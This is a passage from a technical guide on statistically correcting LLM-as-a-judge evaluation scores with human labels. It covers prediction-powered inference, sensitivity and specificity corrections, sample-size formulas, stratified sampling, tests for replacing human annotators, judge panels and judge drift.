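This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because a judge that scores a random sample 20 points too high will score the rest about 20 points too high. The quality of the judge affects only the precision of the estimate. In the example, the human label minus the judge's label is 1 on 4% of the outputs that both labelled, −1 on 8% and 0 on the others, so its variance is 0.118. The standard error is √(0.118/100 + 0.120/2,000), or 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the 100 human labels alone.

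With a bad judge, the difference between the two labels can vary more than the human labels do, and the corrected estimate is then less precise than one from the human labels alone. A later version of the method multiplies every judge label in the formula by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best weight here is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 81.2% with a standard error of 3.2 points.

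A team can also correct the pass rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge accepts 76 of the 80 acceptable outputs, a sensitivity of 95%, and rejects 12 of the 20 unacceptable ones, a specificity of 60%. Solving the earlier formula for wrong labels gives

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

or (0.86 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 83.6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes the uncertainty in all three measured rates. With θ for the corrected pass rate, p for the judge's pass rate, q₁ and q₀ for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs that people labelled, it is

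√(p(1 − p)/N + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

The last column of the table below shows the effective sample size, the number of human labels needed to get the same precision without a judge.

| Estimate | Pass rate | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 80.0% | 4.0 points | 100 |
| Prediction-powered | 82.0% | 3.5 points | 129 |
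| Prediction-powered, weighted | 81.2% | 3.2 points | 152 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 83.6% | 5.1 points | 61 |

The last method does worse than ignoring the judge because it divides by 0.55, which magnifies every error, and doesn't directly use the raters' 80% acceptance rate on a random sample.

The correction from sensitivity and specificity has the advantage that the human labels need not come from a random sample of the outputs being scored. Suppose people had labelled outputs from a complaints log, half of them unacceptable. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge's pass rate on that log would be 17.5 points too high, and prediction-powered inference would wrongly lower A's pass rate to 68.5%. The correction from sensitivity and specificity would still give 83.6%. Lee and colleagues prove that their estimate stays unbiased in such cases, as long as the judge is as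 good at recognising acceptable and unacceptable outputs in the labelled set as in the set being scored. Complaints may involve subtler faults than everyday outputs do, so this condition is worth checking.

### A separate correction for each assistant

Correcting B's pass rate using the judge's errors on A's outputs can give the wrong ranking. Suppose B's true pass rate is 75% and its bad answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 45% on B's outputs and 60% on A's. The judge then accepts 85% of B's outputs. Correcting this figure with A's error rates gives B a pass rate of 81.8%, so B appears to beat A, whose true rate is 80%.

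*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using the same correction for different models, and to report how much the judge's ability to separate good outputs from bad ones differs between models, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing the correction, but in a small study an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. With only 20 unacceptable outputs, the standard error of the specificity is 11 points, so the team could easily miss a drop from 60% to 45%. Collecting human labels on both assistants' outputs is safer, ideally for the same prompts. The team can then subtract B's label from A's on each prompt, do the same for the judge's labels, and apply prediction-powered inference to the differences.

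### How many human labels are still needed

The saving depends mainly on R², the share of the variance in human labels that the judge's labels explain. It is the square of their correlation and equals 0.36 in the example. Kim's sample-size formula starts from n*, the number of human labels the team would need without a judge. If the judge labels N outputs and people label n of them, the two designs are equally precise when

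σ²/n* = σ²/N + (1/n − 1/N) × σ²(1 − R²).

The first term on the right is the variance if people had labelled all N outputs. The second is the penalty for the outputs that only the judge has labelled, and it shrinks as the judge gets better at predicting people. Solving for n gives

n = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

If the judge scores 2,000 outputs (N) and R² is 0.7, the team needs 60 / 0.93, or about 65, human labels to match the precision of 200 human labels alone. Judging more outputs would save at most five more human labels, because the number needed cannot fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60.

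| R² | Human labels needed with 400 judged outputs | With 2,000 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.36 | 157 | 133 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and small pilots give unreliable estimates. If a pilot of 50 outputs gives an R² of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. If the true value is 0.5, a team that buys 65 labels based on that pilot gets the precision of 126 human labels instead of the 200 it planned for.

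Disagreement between people also limits R², since even a perfect judge cannot predict the noise in single labels. In the earlier variance example, differences between outputs accounted for only 0.04 of a label's variance of 0.16, so R² could not exceed 0.25, and matching the precision of 200 human labels would take at least 150. The saving is probably smaller when the team compares A with B on shared prompts, since sharing prompts already removes some of the variation a judge could explain. Large savings are more likely on questions with a definite answer, where people disagree less, than on questions of taste.

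### When the judge is no better than the model

The saving in human labels is limited on factual questions too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and 80% of the judge's verdicts are right. A judge could reach that accuracy by accepting every answer, but its verdicts would then give the team no information. The most informative judge with that accuracy never accepts a wrong answer and rejects a quarter of the right ones. Its verdicts have an R² of 0.375 with the human labels, so adding them to 100 human labels gives at most the precision of 100 / (1 − 0.375) = 160 human labels. If the judge and the model are equally accurate and right more than half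 the time, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most twice the model's accuracy. This limit approaches a doubling as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. It matters most for the newest models, because a team testing the best model available may have no stronger judge.

Tests with current models also show little saving. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to two multiple-choice tests, using the answer keys in place of human labels. They corrected the results using the judges' sensitivity and specificity. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, only 6 of the 56 pairs of model and judge needed fewer labels than checking answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but correcting those verdicts would have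 taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. The largest saving, about 31%, came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. These figures assume unlimited free judgements and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers to label, so real savings would be lower.

The choice of correction is part of the problem. When people label a random sample and judgements are unlimited, the sensitivity-and-specificity estimate has 1/R² times the variance of the weighted prediction-powered estimate. The sensitivity-and-specificity estimate therefore beats human labels alone only if R² is above one half, and by the calculation above, a judge no better than the model it judges cannot reach that. In large samples, the weighted estimate is never worse than human labels alone. With Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, it would have made each human label worth up to 1.25 labels used without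 the judge.

A team with several judges at different prices can combine them. Cowen-Breen and colleagues calculate how many labels to buy from each, using the judges' prices and how closely their scores correlate. In their experiments, the method relied mostly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added expensive ones as it grew. The method needs some labelled data to estimate those correlations.

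### Choosing which outputs people label

The judge's scores can also help a team choose which outputs humans should label. The simplest way is to sort the outputs into bands by judge score and draw a random sample from each band in proportion to its size. The team averages the human labels within each band, then combines the averages, weighting each by its band's share of all outputs.

The earlier example has two bands, the outputs the judge accepts (86%) and those it rejects (14%). Raters accepted 76 of the 84 sampled outputs in the first band and 4 of the 16 in the second, so the estimate is 0.86 × 0.905 + 0.14 × 0.25 = 81.3%. This almost equals the weighted prediction-powered estimate, because both methods adjust for the sample containing slightly too few outputs that the judge accepts.

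Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested what more elaborate methods add to these bands. They hid the labels in four datasets that people had already labelled in full, then revealed only those that a method selected, usually a quarter of the total. Three datasets contained preferences between chatbot answers. The fourth, AttributedQA, contained 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems, with labels for whether the cited evidence supported the answer.

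Sampling in proportion within ten bands accounted for most of the reduction in error. Without the bands, the mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as high on the preference data, and nearly three times as high for one AttributedQA system. Corrections without bands reduced the error on the preference data by about 4% to 38%. With bands, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27% in the main settings, because bands and corrections largely use the same information. Even this small range overstates what a real team would gain, since the researchers calculated the correction from the complete human labels, which a team would not have.

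Using too many bands leaves too few labels in each. One dataset had four kinds of task, so splitting each kind into ten bands made 40 groups. With 100 labels, 30 of these groups received only two labels each. Five bands per kind of task worked better.

A further step is to collect extra labels in the bands where people's labels vary most. Liu and colleagues first predicted this variation from the judge's scores. The error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut the top band's labels from 25 to 5 because the judge was almost certain about the answers in it, although people had accepted only 77% of them.

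Another option is to spend a fifth of the labels on a pilot and use it to learn where people's answers vary, then allocate the remaining labels accordingly. This allocation did worse than one based on the judge's scores for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations gave a lower error than using the judge's scores alone for 17 systems, but nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. With the pilot-based allocation alone, coverage was 75% to 91%. One reason is that pilot labels influence their own weight in the result. If the pilot labels in a band happen to match the judge, the band gets few further labels that could correct the chance match. On the preference data, the averaged allocation helped in only one of eight settings.

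More accurate scores for individual systems did not always lead to better choices between them. With 100 labels per system, the allocation based on the judge's scores picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for plain proportional sampling. Yet with 250 labels, it gave a lower score error for most systems. A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems' scores, which can grow even when the errors in most individual scores shrink.

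Other selection methods have had mixed results or serve a different purpose:

- **Picking individual outputs.** Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that favour outputs on which the judge's prediction is doubtful. One of them beat its own version with uniform sampling for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat proportional bands for only four. The other beat the bands for seven.
- **More labels where the judge is weak.** Kim calculates that a study can save up to 12.9% of its human labels this way if R² is 0.8 on one kind of item and 0.1 on another. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%.
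- **Bands based on the tested model's confidence.** Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers by how sure the model reported being. With 200 labels, proportional sampling had a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from every band raised the error to 4.6 points, because it spent many labels on bands that contained few answers. The models were often overconfident, but this did no harm, since the team used their confidence only for sorting.
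- **Choosing a typical subset.** Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets and keep the one on which the judge's correlation with other models is closest to its value on the full dataset. This cut the labels needed by 32.5%, but it estimates how reliable the judge is and does not give the tested model's score.
- **Choosing which models to compare.** Leaderboards often collect more comparisons between closely ranked models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine such comparisons with a judge's predictions, and give each human label a weight of one divided by the probability of choosing that pair. They prove that an imperfect judge does not remove the need to keep choosing some pairs at random.

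Proportional sampling within a few bands is the best method to start with because it needs no pilot or fitted correction, and the score remains an average of human labels.

### Replacing people altogether

Some teams want to know whether they can stop collecting human labels once they have tested a judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three raters who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items:

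1. Set one rater aside. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater agrees more with the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of the judge.
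4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than a rater on 12, worse on 15 and equally well on 73. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 85% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 88%. The standard error of the difference is 5.2 points. With a margin of 10 points, the method's suggestion for crowdworkers, the judge does not win. With 15 points, its suggestion for skilled annotators, the judge wins before correcting for multiple tests. The result therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the team is willing to trade for a lower price.

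In crowdwork, different people usually label different items, which rules out this test. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that works on such data. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people, it must stay above 0.56 after the swap.

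Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items with three human labels each. In simulations with that many items and labels, 88% of the judges that were more accurate than people passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt, although trying up to five prompts also makes a lucky pass more likely. Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a test of persuasiveness, so a pass on one task is not evidence that a judge will pass on another.

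A judge can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority. On the DICES chatbot-safety conversations, four judges passed when compared with the whole panel, but only one passed within every demographic group. A pass is also weak evidence when people hardly agree with one another. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

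Neither test shows that the judge's average is right. A judge can agree well with individual raters and still overrate B by three points relative to A, which would cut A's five-point lead to two. A team that has paid for 300 human labels to run the test can also use them to correct the score.

### Panels of judges

Using many judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues gave 32 language models the ChaosNLI items, each of which has 100 human labels, and compared the distribution of the models' answers with that of the human labels. On the three parts of the dataset, the panel came as close to the human distribution as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels per item would. An unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

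The variance of a panel's average shows why. If one judge's error has variance v and two judges' errors have an average covariance c, the average of k judges has variance

c + (v − c) / k.

Adding judges reduces only the second term. If the judges' errors were independent, averaging 32 judges would leave 3% of the variance of a single judge. In this panel, averaging 32 judges left 34% to 44%.

A small, varied panel is a better use of money than a large one. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with models that made different mistakes. The replacements were less accurate on their own, but the new panels' majority votes were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their answers were closer to the distribution of human labels. Finding such replacements still requires some human labels.

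### What can undo the savings

A correction can become outdated when the model changes. Suppose a new version of A writes more confidently, and the judge now overrates it by nine points instead of four. If the team still subtracts four points, it will report a five-point improvement that didn't happen. A fresh sample of 100 human labels would not reliably reveal the change, because each measured correction has a standard error of about 3.4 points. It is therefore risky to keep the old correction just because a test finds no change. The team should instead use the fresh labels in calculating the new version's own score. At $5.21 each, the 100 labels cost $521 per version.

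The judge can change too, for example when a provider updates the model behind it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than comparisons between answers when the judge changes. A team should keep the judge's version and prompt the same where it can. After any change, it should run the new judge on all the outputs the team is comparing, including those that people have labelled.

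No method in this section removes errors that people and the judge share. If hurried raters and the judge both mistake length for quality, they will agree, the measured correction will be close to zero, and B's long replies will keep their unfair advantage. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such errors.

Random mistakes in the human labels reduce the saving by lowering R², and they also pull the corrected score towards the raters' own wrong average. Raters who secretly use a chatbot do more damage. If 40% of the human labels in the example were copies of the judge's verdicts, the measured correction would fall from 4 points to 2.4, and the estimate would rise from 82% to 83.6%. The standard error would also shrink, because the labels would match the judge more often. The same can happen when raters see the judge's label before choosing their own. With only 65 human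 labels supporting a score for 2,000 outputs, each label matters more than it would in a study without a judge, so it is worth spending some of the money saved on checking them.
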